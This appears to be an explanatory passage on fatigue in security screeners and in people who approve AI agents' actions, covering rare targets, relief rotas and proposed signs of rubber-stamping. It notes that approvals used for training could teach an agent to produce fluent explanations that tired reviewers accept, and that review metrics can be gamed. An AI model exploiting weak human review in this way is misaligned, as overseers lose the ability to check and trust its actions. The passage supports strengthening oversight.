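The first sign is ambiguous because rare targets have the same effect as long spells. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people also look at fewer of the objects in each image when targets are rare. If the pattern lasts all day and breaks make no difference, adding planted items will probably help more than adding reliefs.

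Reliefs are often skipped because there are too few staff. Supervisors can check for this by putting the number of people actually present into the staffing formula. If the formula gives a break of only three minutes, telling reviewers to follow the rota won't help.

Misses after changeovers and misses late in spells call for opposite remedies, because shorter spells add changeovers.

To monitor people who oversee AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, whether reviewers spend no longer on complex actions than on simple ones, and whether they still ask for extra information when the stakes rise. These proposals are not backed by data. Developers may also use approvals to train the agent, which is another reason to act on these signs. A tired reviewer who accepts any fluent explanation could teach the agent to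 produce more of them.

Mitchell and colleagues add that these measures are subject to Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to aim for it. A reviewer who knows her manager watches decision times can leave an image on screen for five more seconds without looking at it. It is therefore safer to judge the rota by the whole team's results and to keep individual speeds out of decisions about pay and promotion.
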